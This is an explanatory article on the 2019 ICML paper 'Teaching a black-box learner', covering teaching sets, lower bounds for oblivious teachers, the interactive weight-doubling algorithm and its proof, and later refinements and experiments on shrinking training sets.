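# Teaching a Black-Box Learner (Dasgupta, Hsu, Poulis and Zhu, 2019)

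## Teaching sets, and why examples fixed in advance fail when the learner is unknown

Machine teaching is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies how to choose training data. In ordinary machine learning, a program looks for a model that fits the data it receives, whereas in machine teaching the teacher already knows which model the learner should end with and looks for a small set of examples that will lead the learner to it. The teacher may be a person training an electronic assistant, a tutoring program with a human student, a machine passing a classifier to another machine of a different design, or an attacker planting training data in a spam filter. None of them can copy the model directly into the learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who knows how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic,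 but can teach this to students only by showing them well-chosen rocks.

Much of the theory of teaching assumes that the teacher knows a lot about the learner. In June 2019, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu, Stefanos Poulis and Xiaojin Zhu published *Teaching a black-box learner* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked how well a teacher can do without such knowledge, and whether testing the learner between lessons helps. They proved that a teacher who chooses all the examples in advance may have to provide every one available, while a teacher who tests the learner along the way can find a much smaller set.

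### Teaching sets

The instance space X is a finite pool of m items, and a classifier gives each item a label, 0 or 1. The learner's hypothesis class H is the set of N classifiers it can produce. One of these is the target h*, which the teacher wants the learner to end up with. The teacher shows the learner items from X with the labels that h* gives them, and the learner replies with a classifier from H. A consistent learner always replies with a classifier that agrees with every example shown so far.

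A set S of labeled items is a teaching set if h* is the only classifier in H that agrees with all the labels. A consistent learner that receives such a set must end with h*, whatever algorithm it runs. The smallest teaching set has size t. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how hard a whole class is to teach by its teaching dimension, the number of examples a teacher needs to single out any target in the class. Two other groups developed the idea independently at about the same time.

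Thresholds on a line show how small a teaching set can be. Let X be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and let H contain every rule of the form "label x with 1 if x is at least w, and with 0 otherwise". Many values of w label the pool identically, so H has only 1,001 different members. If the target has w = 400.5, the teacher shows the learner 400 with label 0 and 401 with label 1. The first example rules out every threshold of 400 or below, and the second rules out every threshold above 401. The remaining thresholds all label the pool exactly as the target does, so two examples are enough, and they would be enough even if X held a billion numbers.

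Zhu and colleagues compare teaching with other ways of learning a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner given random examples needs about 1,000 of them, because the gap around the boundary shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. A learner that picks its own questions needs about 10, using binary search. A teacher needs two examples, however small the permitted error.

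But the teacher could settle on 400 and 401 only by knowing that the learner uses thresholds. Suppose the learner can also produce intervals, with label 1 between two cut-offs and 0 outside them. The rule "1 from 401 to 600, 0 elsewhere" fits both examples and gets 400 items wrong. Adding a third example, 1,000 with label 1, rules out every interval except the target. If the learner can produce every possible labelling of the pool, the teacher needs all 1,000 examples, since any item left out could have either label. The pool and target stay the same, but changing H raises t from 2 to 3 to 1,000.

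Dasgupta and colleagues think it is unrealistic in many cases to assume that the teacher knows H. A teacher generally has no idea what a human student's possible hypotheses are. With a neural network, the teacher may know the general type of model but not the number of layers or the other settings, and even a teacher who knew them would have no obvious way to turn them into a teaching set. A teacher who does know H can choose all the examples beforehand, without watching the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues call this oblivious teaching.

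### What other models let the teacher know

Dasgupta and colleagues, citing the survey by Zhu and colleagues, sort earlier work by whether the learner must agree with all its examples and whether the teacher knows the learner fully.

Consistency is a restrictive assumption, because many ordinary learners do not fit their data exactly. The survey's example is ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising steep slopes. To teach it the line y = x with a single example, when the penalty has weight 1, the teacher has to choose a point off the line, and (1, 2) works. The penalty reduces the slope from 2 to 1, so the finished model predicts 1 at x = 1, where its only example had 2. The teacher also has to know the penalty's weight, because with a weight of 2 the same example produces a slope of 2/3.

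Zhu and colleagues place students on a scale according to how much the teacher knows about them. The teacher knows a "clearbox" student's algorithm and settings completely. A "blackbox" student is at the other end, and the teacher can only give it data and get back a measure of how far the result is from the goal. A "graybox" student lies in between, for instance one known to run ridge regression with an unknown penalty.

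The classic theory of the teaching dimension assumes a consistent learner and a fully informed teacher. Much of the newer work drops both assumptions, but Dasgupta and colleagues drop only the second. Their learner must agree with its examples, but the teacher knows neither its hypothesis class H nor its algorithm, and sees only the predictions of the classifiers it returns. Their only substantive assumption about the class is that H contains the target, which Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) later relaxed in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which the learner makes mistakes when it checks which concepts fit the examples and the teacher knows what those mistakes are.

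Earlier work on "unknown" learners hid much less from the teacher. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018), the teacher and the learner describe the same items by different features, and the teacher cannot see the learner's parameters. But the teacher knows the learner's loss function and knows that the learner is a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example. The teacher queries the learner's predictions to build a copy of it in the teacher's own features, then picks examples to suit the copy. If the learner returns numerical predictions, the teacher can recover the copy exactly with one independent query for each of the teacher's features. If it returns only labels, the copy is approximate, and the teacher must also know the overall size of the learner's weights.

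Melo and colleagues, in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (2018), studied a learner that estimates an average and starts from a prior guess. A teacher who knows the prior can correct the estimate with a single well-chosen number, but if the teacher has the prior wrong, the error shrinks only as 1/n after n examples. In a simulation, a teacher who asked the learner for its current estimate achieved with 4 examples what took 20 without asking. The researchers also had 62 engineering students guess the average rent in an undisclosed American city. The students whose answers guided the choice of examples did best, while those given examples planned from a model of the student performed closer to the students given random examples. This is good evidence that a wrong model of the learner makes teaching less effective, but the teacher in this study still began with a model, whereas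 Dasgupta and colleagues start with none.

### A learner that may use any one of several features

Suppose the teacher knows that the learner's class is one of H₁, …, H_k, each of which contains the target and has a teaching set of size t. An oblivious teacher can always succeed by combining the k teaching sets, which takes at most tk examples. Dasgupta and colleagues built a case in which the teacher cannot do better, even by choosing items close to the true boundary as with the thresholds, because items close to the boundary for one learner are far from it for another.

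With k = 3, the pool has six points: (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and their negatives. The target gives label 1 to the three points with positive coordinates and label 0 to the three with negative ones. Each possible learner applies a threshold to a single coordinate and gives label 1 to values above it. A threshold at 0 reproduces the target on any coordinate, so all three learners' hypothesis classes contain the target.

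| The learner uses | Values of the three positive points | Smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|
| coordinate 1 | 1, 2, 2 | (1, 2, 3) and its negative |
| coordinate 2 | 2, 1, 3 | (2, 1, 3) and its negative |
| coordinate 3 | 3, 3, 1 | (2, 3, 1) and its negative |

A teacher who knew the coordinate would need two examples. Suppose an oblivious teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3) and the learner uses coordinate 2. On that coordinate, the positive examples it has seen have the values 2 and 3, and all the negative examples lie at −1 or below. A threshold at 1.5 fits all of these examples but wrongly labels (2, 1, 3) as 0, because its second coordinate is 1. If the teacher had left out (−2, −1, −3) instead, a threshold at −1.5 would fit the remaining examples but wrongly label the missing point as 1. The same argument applies to each coordinate, so the teacher must show all six points.

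Theorem 1 is the same statement for any k. The pool has 2k points, each class has a teaching set of size 2, and the only set that serves every class is the whole pool. With 1,000 possible features, a teacher needs 2 examples if it knows which feature is the right one and 2,000 if it doesn't. The classes are also simple, since each has VC dimension 1. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. (A threshold can give a single point either label, but it can never label the lower of two points 1 and the higher 0.) So even with a guarantee that the learner's class is simple and easy to teach, a teacher who doesn't know the class must still show the whole pool.

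### Learners that differ only in where they allow exceptions

In Theorem 1, the problem arises because learners see the data differently. Theorem 2 shows that it can arise even when they see the data the same way. The target labels every item 0. Every other classifier is an all-but-one rule, which labels one particular item 1 and the rest 0. The pool is divided into k equal blocks, and the class H_j contains the target and the all-but-one rules for the items in block j. A learner with class H_j can therefore give label 1 only to an item in block j.

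Suppose 12 items are divided into three blocks of four. A teacher who knows the block must show all four of its items with label 0, because the learner could otherwise return a rule that gives label 1 only to an omitted item. A teacher who does not know the block must show all 12 for the same reason. In general, with m items in k blocks, t is m/k and the oblivious teacher needs m examples, which is again tk. These classes also have VC dimension 1, since no rule in them gives label 1 to two items. The gap is largest when each block has a single item, where the teacher needs one example if it knows the class and m otherwise.

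### Why "all of X" can mean "random examples"

Dasgupta and colleagues write in their abstract that a teacher who does not interact "can do no better than providing random examples", but in their theorems the teacher gives the learner all of X. The two statements are consistent because of where X comes from.

Teaching sets need a finite pool of instances, but most real instance spaces are infinite or nearly so. A random sample of m instances from the data distribution can serve as the finite pool X. If the original class has VC dimension d, a sample of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is large enough that, with high probability, every classifier in the class that agrees with the target on all of X has an error rate of at most ε on new data. Restricting the class to X also makes it finite, because a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most about m^d ways. A teacher who gives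 the learner all of X is therefore giving it the same kind of random sample it would have received without a teacher.

The interactive teacher's set grows far more slowly, in proportion to t·d·log²(d/ε). With d = 10 and t fixed, lowering ε from a thousandth to a millionth multiplies d/ε by 1,000 but the size of the set by only about three.

Both theorems are about exact teaching, and in both constructions leaving out examples causes little error. If the teacher shows only (1, 2, 3) and its negative, any of the three one-coordinate learners makes at most one mistake in six. For general k, the corresponding two points leave at most one mistake in 2k. Under the all-but-one rules, a learner that has seen no examples makes at most one mistake. On a large pool, a teacher who accepts a small error rate could therefore ignore the problem, but not when each item makes up a large enough share of the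 pool. If X consists of 1/(2ε) items that turn up equally often, one mistake means an error rate of 2ε, twice what the teacher will accept, so the teacher needs the whole pool again. Some unknown learners therefore require on the order of 1/ε examples.

The results also describe the worst case. If every class on the shortlist puts thresholds on the same coordinate, two examples suffice, and three candidate classes with teaching sets of 20 never require more than 60. The proofs also allow for a learner that picks, among the classifiers that fit the examples, the one least helpful to the teacher. A support vector machine instead puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Having seen −1 and 2 on either side of the boundary on coordinate 2, it would set the threshold at 0.5 rather than 1.5 and label the missing point (2, 1, 3) correctly. A teacher who knew the learner worked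 this way could leave that point out.

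## How the interactive teacher finds a small teaching set

An interactive teacher works in rounds. In each round the teacher sends one or more labelled examples, and the consistent learner replies with a new classifier. The teacher can run this classifier on any item to see what label it gives. Dasgupta and colleagues call this a probe and compare it to giving a human learner a quiz. A probe adds nothing to the learner's training data, so the teacher can run the classifier on all m items in the pool and list the ones it gets wrong.

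The hard part is deciding which mistakes to correct. A classifier may be wrong on half the pool, so correcting every mistake could take m/2 examples. Correcting one mistake at a time can be just as slow. In the earlier example of thresholds on the numbers 1 to 1,000, the target gives label 1 from 401 upwards. Suppose the learner first returns "1 from 1,000 upwards". If the teacher corrects 999, the learner can move its boundary down by just one. The same can happen at 998, and so on. The teacher may send 599 examples this way, although the example 401 alone would have ruled out all these classifiers.

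### Teaching as a covering problem

Each labelled example rules out the classifiers in H that get it wrong, and a teaching set has to rule out all but the target. Finding a small teaching set is therefore a case of set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. The elements are the classifiers other than the target, and each example stands for the set of classifiers it rules out.

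The black-box teacher doesn't know the elements, because H is hidden. But the learner reveals one wrong classifier in each round, and the probes show which examples would rule it out. In *The Online Set Cover Problem*, Alon, Awerbuch and colleagues had already solved a version in which elements arrive one at a time. The algorithm must cover each element on arrival and can't take back any set it has chosen. With m sets and n elements, it chooses at most on the order of log m · log n times as many sets as the best possible cover.

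Alon and colleagues first describe an algorithm that makes random choices and then remove the randomness, but removing it requires knowing all the sets and elements in advance. The teacher doesn't know these, so Dasgupta and colleagues use a randomised version.

### The algorithm

The teacher gives each item x a weight, which grows as the learner's classifiers mislabel x, and a random sending threshold T(x), which is unrelated to the threshold classifiers in the examples. The teacher draws the sending thresholds from an exponential distribution with rate λ, so T(x) exceeds a given value w with probability e^(−λw). It sets λ = ln(N/δ), where N is the size of H or an upper bound on it, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

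1. Give each item x the weight w(x) = 1/m and draw its sending threshold T(x).
2. Probe the learner's current classifier h on all of X. Call the set of items it gets wrong Δ(h). If Δ(h) is empty, accept h and stop.
3. While the weights in Δ(h) total less than 1, double each of them. After each doubling, send every item in Δ(h) whose weight has passed its sending threshold, with its correct label, unless the learner already has it.
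4. Return to step 2 with the learner's next classifier.

If a classifier is wrong on half the pool, its mistakes start with a total weight of 1/2, and the teacher doubles their weights once, to 2/m each. The teacher then sends at most λ of them on average. With a pool of a million items, N of about a million and δ = 0.1, that is about 16 out of 500,000. If a classifier is wrong on only one item, that item's weight has to reach 1, and the teacher is almost certain to send it. Items that are repeatedly misclassified end up with large weights, and the teacher tends to send them first.

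Suppose the pool is the numbers 1 to 8, the target labels numbers from 5 upwards as 1, and the learner uses threshold classifiers. Then m = 8, N = 9 and the best teaching set is {4, 5}. With δ = 0.1, λ is ln 90, or about 4.5. The learner returns "1 from 7 upwards", which is wrong on 5 and 6. These items each have weight 1/8, for a total of 1/4. Doubling their weights twice brings each to 1/2 and the total to 1. Each item has a chance of e^(−λ/2), or about 10.5%, of having a sending threshold above 1/2, so the chance that the teacher sends neither is e^(−λ) = 1/90.

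About 80% of the time the teacher sends both 5 and 6. If it sends only 6, the learner can next return "1 from 6 upwards", which is wrong only on 5. The weight of 5 is already 1/2, so one more doubling brings it to 1. If the teacher sends neither, the learner can return the same classifier again. The weights in Δ(h) already total 1, so the teacher does not double them again and the procedure never ends. The parameter δ limits the chance of this failure.

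The published pseudocode needs a small correction. In it, the teacher sends an item when a doubling causes the item's weight to exceed its sending threshold for the first time. Read literally, this rule excludes any item whose threshold is below 1/m, because its weight exceeds the threshold from the start. In the example, 43% of items would have such a threshold, and the chance of sending neither 5 nor 6 would rise from 1/90 to about 29%. For the proof to work, the teacher must send such an item no later than its first doubling, as in step 3 above.

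The teacher would still send nothing if a classifier were wrong on all eight items, because their weights total 1 before any doubling. The teacher can fix this by sending every item with T(x) below 1/m before the first round. This adds at most λ examples on average, which the bound below already includes. Alon and colleagues instead start their weights at 1/(2m), so no element initially has a total above 1/2.

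### The guarantee

Theorem 3 makes two statements, in which lg is the logarithm to base 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm halts within t·lg(2m) rounds. The expected number of examples it sends is at most

(1 + t·lg(2m)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For the eight-item pool, the bound is (1 + 2·4)·ln 90, or about 40. This is uninformative, since the teacher never repeats an item and so sends at most eight. For thresholds with δ = 0.1, the bound drops below the size of the pool only once the pool has about 120 items. It then grows very slowly, to about 211 for 1,000 items and about 690 for a million. The last figure is about 345 times the optimum of 2, but an oblivious teacher with no knowledge of H may have to send all million items.

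### Counting the doublings

Lemma 4, one of the proof's three parts, limits how often the teacher can double weights. The teacher doubles the weights in Δ(h) only when they total less than 1, so each weight is below 1 before a doubling and never exceeds 2. A smallest teaching set has t items, and every wrong classifier must get at least one of them wrong, since otherwise the set would not rule it out. Every doubling step therefore doubles the weight of at least one of these t items. A weight that starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2 can double at most lg(2m) times, so there are at most t·lg(2m) doubling steps.

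The lemma also limits the total weight of the pool. The total starts at 1, and each doubling step adds the current weight of Δ(h), which is less than 1, so the total never exceeds 1 + t·lg(2m). The teacher doesn't need to know t or the best teaching set.

### Lemma 5 and the missing independence

Lemma 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at the end of every round the items sent so far rule out every wrong classifier h for which the weights in Δ(h) total at least 1. When this holds, any wrong classifier the learner returns has a total below 1 and so causes at least one doubling. By Lemma 4, the learner can then return at most t·lg(2m) wrong classifiers before it has to return the target.

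Dasgupta and colleagues prove the lemma by fixing a wrong classifier h and looking at the first moment when the weights in Δ(h) total at least 1. The teacher has not sent a given item x in Δ(h) if T(x) is at least w(x), which has probability e^(−λw(x)). Multiplying these probabilities over Δ(h) gives the probability that the teacher has sent none of its items, e^(−λ·w(Δ(h))), where w(Δ(h)) is the total weight. This is at most e^(−λ), which equals δ/N. There are at most N wrong classifiers, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most δ.

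The multiplication treats the weights as fixed, but they depend on the sending thresholds. The thresholds determine which examples the learner receives, the examples affect which classifiers it returns, and the classifiers determine which weights the teacher doubles. In the eight-item pool, item 5 can have weight 1/2 after the first round. Its weight can then reach 1 only if the teacher didn't send it in that round, because a consistent learner would classify it correctly after receiving it. A weight of 1 is therefore evidence that the item's threshold is high. Given that weight, the chance that the threshold is above 1 is about 10.5%, whereas the formula in the proof gives 1/90, or about 1.1%.

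Freitas Filho (2023) raises this problem in an appendix to his doctoral thesis from Rio de Janeiro, *Aprendizado com Restrição de Tempo*. He says it is unclear whether the proof treats the weights as fixed or random, and objects that it seems to assume an independence that doesn't hold. He also reports an explanation that Dasgupta gave in 2020: if the teacher has not yet sent an item, the chance that the item remains unsent after its weight rises depends only on the size of the rise. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if T(x) is known to exceed w, it exceeds w + r with probability e^(−λr). Freitas Filho considers this insight useful but thinks it does not by itself deal with the dependence between rounds.

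Freitas Filho's own repair uses a lemma about a sequence of events whose probabilities may depend on everything that happened before. Each event has some chance of failing to occur, given the history up to that point. The probability that both none of the events occurs and these chances multiply to at most α is itself at most α. Applying the lemma to the events "the teacher sends an item that rules out h in this round" leads to a formal proof of Lemma 5 for a deterministic learner. Freitas Filho states that the algorithm and results of Dasgupta and colleagues are correct.

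A shorter repair uses a single hypothetical run. We fix a wrong classifier h, the sending thresholds of all items outside Δ(h), and any random choices the learner makes, and suppose that the teacher never sends an item from Δ(h). What the learner sees in this run, its answers, and all the weights then do not depend on the thresholds inside Δ(h). If the total weight of Δ(h) ever reaches 1 in this run, the quantities we fixed determine when that happens and what the weights are at that moment.

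The real run is identical to the imagined one until the teacher first sends an item from Δ(h). So the lemma can fail for h only if every item in Δ(h) has a sending threshold at least as high as its weight in the imagined run at that moment. Those weights do not depend on the thresholds of the items in Δ(h), so multiplying the probabilities is now valid, and the product is again at most δ/N. This bound holds for any fixed values of the other thresholds and of the learner's random choices, so it also holds on average over them. The argument requires that the learner see only the examples and not the sending thresholds.

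This step needs its own proof because the usual analysis of randomised online set cover doesn't apply. Gupta explains in a lecture in *Online Algos* that the standard model fixes the elements and their order beforehand, so they cannot depend on the algorithm's random choices. A learner's next classifier does depend on those choices, because it must agree with the examples the learner has just received. Freitas Filho notes that under more general kinds of dependence, an algorithm is known to need m examples. Teaching avoids this requirement because H is fixed before the teacher draws any thresholds, so it is enough to check at most N classifiers one by one and add up the risks.

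### Counting the examples

Lemma 6 bounds the expected number of examples the teacher sends. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the teacher sends item x with probability 1 − e^(−λw(x)), where w(x) is the item's final weight. This probability is at most λw(x), so the expected number of examples is at most λ times the total final weight. By Lemma 4, that total is at most 1 + t·lg(2m). Since λ = ln N + ln(1/δ), the expected number is at most (1 + t·lg(2m))(ln N + ln(1/δ)), which is the bound in Theorem 3.

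The final weight also depends on the thresholds, so this proof has the same weakness, but the memoryless property repairs it. When a doubling raises an unsent item's weight by r, the teacher sends the item with probability 1 − e^(−λr), which is at most λr. The expected number of examples sent in each doubling step is therefore at most λ times the rise in total weight. The batch sent before the first round adds at most λ times the starting total of 1. In every run, the starting total and all the rises add up to at most 1 + t·lg(2m), so the bound holds.

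### Why the bound contains two logarithms

Part of the excess over t comes from the difficulty of set cover and would remain even if the learner were not a black box. Set cover is NP-hard, and the best guarantee an efficient algorithm can give, even with full knowledge of the problem, is within a factor of order log n of the optimum for n elements. In teaching, n is roughly N, so an efficient teacher who knew H completely could still need about t·log N examples in the worst case. The other factor, log m, arises because the teacher meets the wrong classifiers one at a time. Gupta makes the same comparison, with a factor of log n for the offline problem and log m · log n for the online one.

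A construction based on one of Gupta's lower bounds shows where the log m comes from. It has 1,024 items at the leaves of a binary tree of depth 10, and the target labels every item 0. Each node, including each leaf, has a wrong classifier that assigns label 1 to every item at or below that node. The learner's class consists of the target and the 11 wrong classifiers on the path from the root to one randomly chosen leaf. The item at that leaf is a teaching set by itself, because all 11 wrong classifiers mislabel it.

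But the learner returns its classifiers from the top down. Any item rules out the top one but has only an even chance of also ruling out the next, since the path could turn either way. The same is true at each level below. A teacher who doesn't know the path needs six examples on average, even with unlimited computing time, although one would have been enough.

Combining this kind of tree with hard cases of ordinary set cover yields both factors at once. Freitas Filho adapts an earlier result of this type to teaching, showing that no polynomial-time teacher can guarantee fewer than some constant times t·log m·log N examples against a worst-case learner, unless NP is contained in BPP. This containment would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists believe. So the algorithm is within a constant factor of the best possible among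 efficient methods that make no further assumptions about the learner.

### What the teacher must know, and how much it must ask

The teacher still needs the pool X, the target's label for every item in it, and an upper bound N on the number of classifiers in H, which must contain the target. It needs no description of the items.

Overestimating N has little effect on the bound, because N enters only through its logarithm, and squaring N just doubles ln N. If the teacher knows the VC dimension d, it can use an upper bound on N of order m^d. A teacher who knows nothing about the richness of H can only take N = 2^m, the number of ways to label the pool. Then ln N is about 0.69m, and the guarantee is worse than sending the whole pool. A refined version of the algorithm, by Cicalese and colleagues, guesses N as it runs.

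The teacher uses far more probes than examples. It tests each classifier on all m items, and the learner may return up to t·lg(2m) wrong classifiers, so the number of probes is of order t·m·log m. For thresholds on a million items, the teacher may need 42 million probes to find about 690 examples.

Some of this work is unavoidable. Under the all-but-one rules of Theorem 2 with a single item in each block, the learner can be wrong on only one item, and the teacher doesn't know which. If the teacher has neither probed nor sent some item, the learner might be wrong on that one, and the teacher couldn't tell. The teacher must therefore probe or send every item in the pool, whatever method it uses. Interaction can replace most of the examples with questions, but there must still be at least m examples and questions in total.

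Dasgupta and colleagues describe the algorithm as better suited to teaching machines than humans, because a computer can quickly label a million items after every lesson, while a human student could not label that many even once.

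## Variants of the method and tests on real data

So far, the teacher has seen only how one classifier labels each item. Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a learner that reveals more by answering 0 or 1 when all the classifiers that fit its examples agree on an item's label, and "undecided" when they disagree.

### Teaching only the undecided items

The teacher shuffles the pool and goes through it once. It asks the learner about each item and sends the correct label only if the learner is undecided. The procedure copies an active learning method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. In active learning, the learner chooses which labels to ask for. The teacher doesn't need weights, sending thresholds or a bound on N.

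The examples the teacher sends always form a teaching set, because they rule out every wrong classifier h. Before the first item in the shuffled order that h mislabels, h agrees with the target on every item, so both fit the learner's examples. They disagree on this first mislabeled item, so the learner must answer "undecided". The teacher then sends the item, which rules out h.

The number of examples depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which is defined by counting, for any number r, the items mislabeled by at least one classifier in H that makes at most r mistakes. θ is the largest value this count divided by r can take. For thresholds, a classifier with at most r mistakes can be wrong only about the r items on each side of the boundary, so the count is at most 2r and θ is 2. If k wrong classifiers each mislabel the same number of items and no two share a mistake, θ is k, and every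 teaching set needs at least k examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the expected number of examples is at most

2 + θ · ln m · ln(Nm).

After k items, every classifier that has agreed with the target so far very likely mislabels at most (m/k)·ln(Nm) items in the whole pool. The learner can be undecided about the next item only if one of these classifiers mislabels it. By the definition of θ, these classifiers together mislabel at most θ·(m/k)·ln(Nm) items, so the teacher sends the next item with probability at most about θ·ln(Nm)/k. Summing these probabilities over all k gives the factor ln m.

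For thresholds on a million items, the bound is about 765 examples. The paper does not work out the true figure, but it is easy to calculate when the target's boundary is in the middle of the pool. The learner is undecided about an item exactly when the item is closer to the boundary than every earlier item on its side. Each side has 500,000 items, and the jth to come up is the closest so far with probability 1/j. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500,000 is about 13.7, so the teacher sends about 27 examples on average from the two sides together. The bound is higher almost entirely because of the factor ln(Nm), about 27.6, which the proof uses to cover all N classifiers at once.

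This method can also do much worse than the weight-doubling algorithm, because θ can be far larger than t. Suppose one item in a pool of 1,000 is special, and each of 999 wrong classifiers mislabels the special item and a different one of the other items. The special item is a teaching set by itself, so t is 1, but θ is 500. The learner is undecided about every item that comes up before the special one, so the teacher sends about 500 examples on average. With δ = 0.1, the weight-doubling teacher has a 99% chance of sending the special item in the first round.

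Answering these questions also takes more work than labelling an item. A machine can try to fit its examples plus the new item twice, once with the item labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. It is undecided if both attempts succeed. For a million items, this could take two million rounds of training. Dasgupta and colleagues think the model is less reasonable for people, and suggest that a human learner might answer "undecided" only when the disagreement is substantial.

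### Shrinking a training set

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the weight-doubling algorithm on a practical task, in which the teacher looks for a small part of a large labelled data set that trains the learner about as well as the whole set. Using the smaller set saves storage, and it can save time if training time grows faster than the data set.

One test used 4,000 points in two crescent shapes, with a support vector machine (SVM) as the learner. An SVM's boundary depends only on some of its training points, called support vectors. Training on all the data produced 123 support vectors, but the teacher needed only 19 examples. It sent them in five batches, so the learner trained on 2, 10, 13, 17 and finally 19 points. The first two points brought its accuracy above 75%. If training time grew with the square of the number of examples, the five runs together would take 923 units of time, compared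 with 16 million for the full set.

On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, an SVM with quadratic boundaries had 32,320 support vectors. The teacher kept 4,445 images, about 7% of the data.

The teacher stopped once the learner's accuracy was within 0.01 of its accuracy after full training, so these small sets did not have to produce the same classifier as the full data. That margin allows up to 40 extra mistakes on the crescents and 600 on MNIST. The guarantee for consistent learners did not apply on MNIST, because even the fully trained SVM made mistakes on its training data. The paper's text includes no comparison with random subsets of the same size, which would help to show how much the teacher's choices mattered.

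The task resembles sample compression, where the class is known and the question is whether one can design a rule that reduces any labelled data set to a fixed number of examples and a learning algorithm that recovers all the labels from those examples. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their method as an adaptive version in which the class is unknown and the teacher must work with the learner's existing algorithm.

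### Weaker assumptions and easier learners

Cicalese and colleagues refined the weight-doubling algorithm in 2020. In each round, their teacher makes a number of random draws proportional to log N, favouring the items whose weights have just risen most, instead of using fixed sending thresholds. If it sends nothing, it reports a failure. Freitas Filho, a member of the group, gives the theorems and detailed results in his thesis.

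These failures let the teacher proceed without knowing N. It starts with a guess of 4 and squares the guess after each failure, to 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Each squaring doubles the work in an attempt, so all the earlier attempts together take at most about as much work as the last one. The total is of the same order as if the teacher had known N from the start.

A second refinement covers targets outside H. The learner now returns a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples it has received, and the teacher wants one that makes the fewest on the whole pool. Let k be that minimum number for the pool. The teacher needs a set of examples that includes at least k + 1 of the mistakes made by each classifier with more than k mistakes on the pool. The best classifier makes at most k mistakes on this set, so the learner will prefer it to any worse one.

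The teacher doesn't know k, but it can find a lower bound. The learner returns a classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples sent so far, so if that classifier makes five, k is at least 5. The teacher stops when a classifier's mistakes on the whole pool equal this lower bound. With high probability, the number of examples is of order t_k·log m·log(m + N), where t_k is the size of the smallest suitable set. If H contains any worse classifier, t_k is at least k + 1. For example, if the best classifier is wrong on 5% of a million items, k is 50,000, so the teacher must send at least 50,001 examples.

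Teaching is easier if the learner does not choose the worst possible classifier each time. Suppose that it always moves to a consistent classifier that is nearly as close as possible to its current one. The distance between two classifiers is the number of items on which they differ. If the first classifier makes e mistakes, later ones cannot make many times more, so the teacher can start the weights at 1/(2e) instead of 1/(2m). This replaces the factor log m with log e. With a million items and a first classifier that makes ten mistakes, the factor falls from about 20 to about 3.

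Freitas Filho's lower bound for efficient teachers holds even if the worst-case learner starts with a classifier that is wrong on only one item, so a good first guess is not enough without the smooth changes.

Another kind of learner returns a batch of classifiers chosen at random from all those that fit its examples. The teacher sends the item that the most classifiers in the batch get wrong, and repeats. Because the batch is a random sample of the classifiers still to be ruled out, the teacher doesn't have to deal with wrong ones one at a time. With high probability, the teacher needs on the order of t·log(N + m) examples. When N is larger than m, this matches the limit for efficient teachers who know H.

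With any of these methods, the teacher may send examples that turn out to be unnecessary. To check an example, the teacher gives it the wrong label and asks the learner to fit it along with the rest of the set. If no classifier in H can do so, the other examples already determine the correct label, and the teacher can drop this one. In 350 simulated runs, this check removed 38% of the examples on average.

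Cicalese and colleagues also made the missing comparison with random subsets, using 12 real data sets and two learners, a random forest and LightGBM. A random forest combines many decision trees built separately, while LightGBM builds its trees in sequence, each improving on those before it. The table shows the average share of the data needed to reach 90%, 95% or 99% of the learner's accuracy with the full data set.

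| Learner and teacher | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, interactive teacher | 10.1% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| Random forest, random examples | 14.7% | 30.4% | 59.9% |
| LightGBM, interactive teacher | 2.8% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| LightGBM, random examples | 3.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |

The interactive teacher's advantage over random examples grows with the accuracy required. Almost any example helps at first, but later the learner already gets most random examples right. To reach the 99% level on MNIST, LightGBM needed about 3,800 images chosen by the teacher or about 37,600 random ones. The teacher did worse than random selection in one case, a set of credit-card records, where LightGBM needed 26.3% of the data with the teacher and 16.7% with random examples.

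"Teaching a Black-Box Learner" measures accuracy on the whole data set, including the examples used for training. A learner that memorises its training data therefore scores higher when the teacher sends it the examples it got wrong. The results are good evidence that the method can shrink a training set, but they don't show that the learner will do better on new data.

### Why fewer examples can take more time

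Filho, Laber and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Constrained Learning*, gave each teacher only as much time as training on the full data took, and measured accuracy on separate test data. They paired five learners with 20 data sets and kept the 68 combinations in which full training took at least ten seconds. One teacher sent random batches, doubling the size of the training set each time, and another was the refined interactive teacher.

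The interactive teacher did worse in 52 of the 68 combinations. With LightGBM on MNIST, it reached 92.5%, compared with 96.0% for random batches and 97.7% for training on the full data set. It did better in the other 16, usually by a small margin. Its two large gains were on Sensorless Drive, a data set about faults in electric drives. With an SVM, it reached 89.1% there, compared with 73.7% for random batches and 74.3% for full training.

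Part of the problem is that the learner must retrain after every batch. Suppose that training on n examples takes n² units of time, and the teacher has 10¹² units, enough for one training run on a million examples. A teacher that adds one example at a time runs out at about 14,400 examples, because the earlier runs use up the time. One that doubles the set each time reaches at least 430,000. The interactive teacher adds only a few examples per round, and it also has to run each new classifier on the whole training set to find the mistakes.

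Time may not be the only reason. When Filho and colleagues made the interactive teacher send about 0.5% of the training set per round, the results hardly changed. A training set made up mostly of examples the learner got wrong also gives a distorted picture of the data. In a constructed case with six points and four imperfect classifiers, when 90% of the teacher's examples were such mistakes, it found the best classifier in only 8% of attempts, even with about two million examples. Training on a random sample of 1,000 was enough to find it every time.

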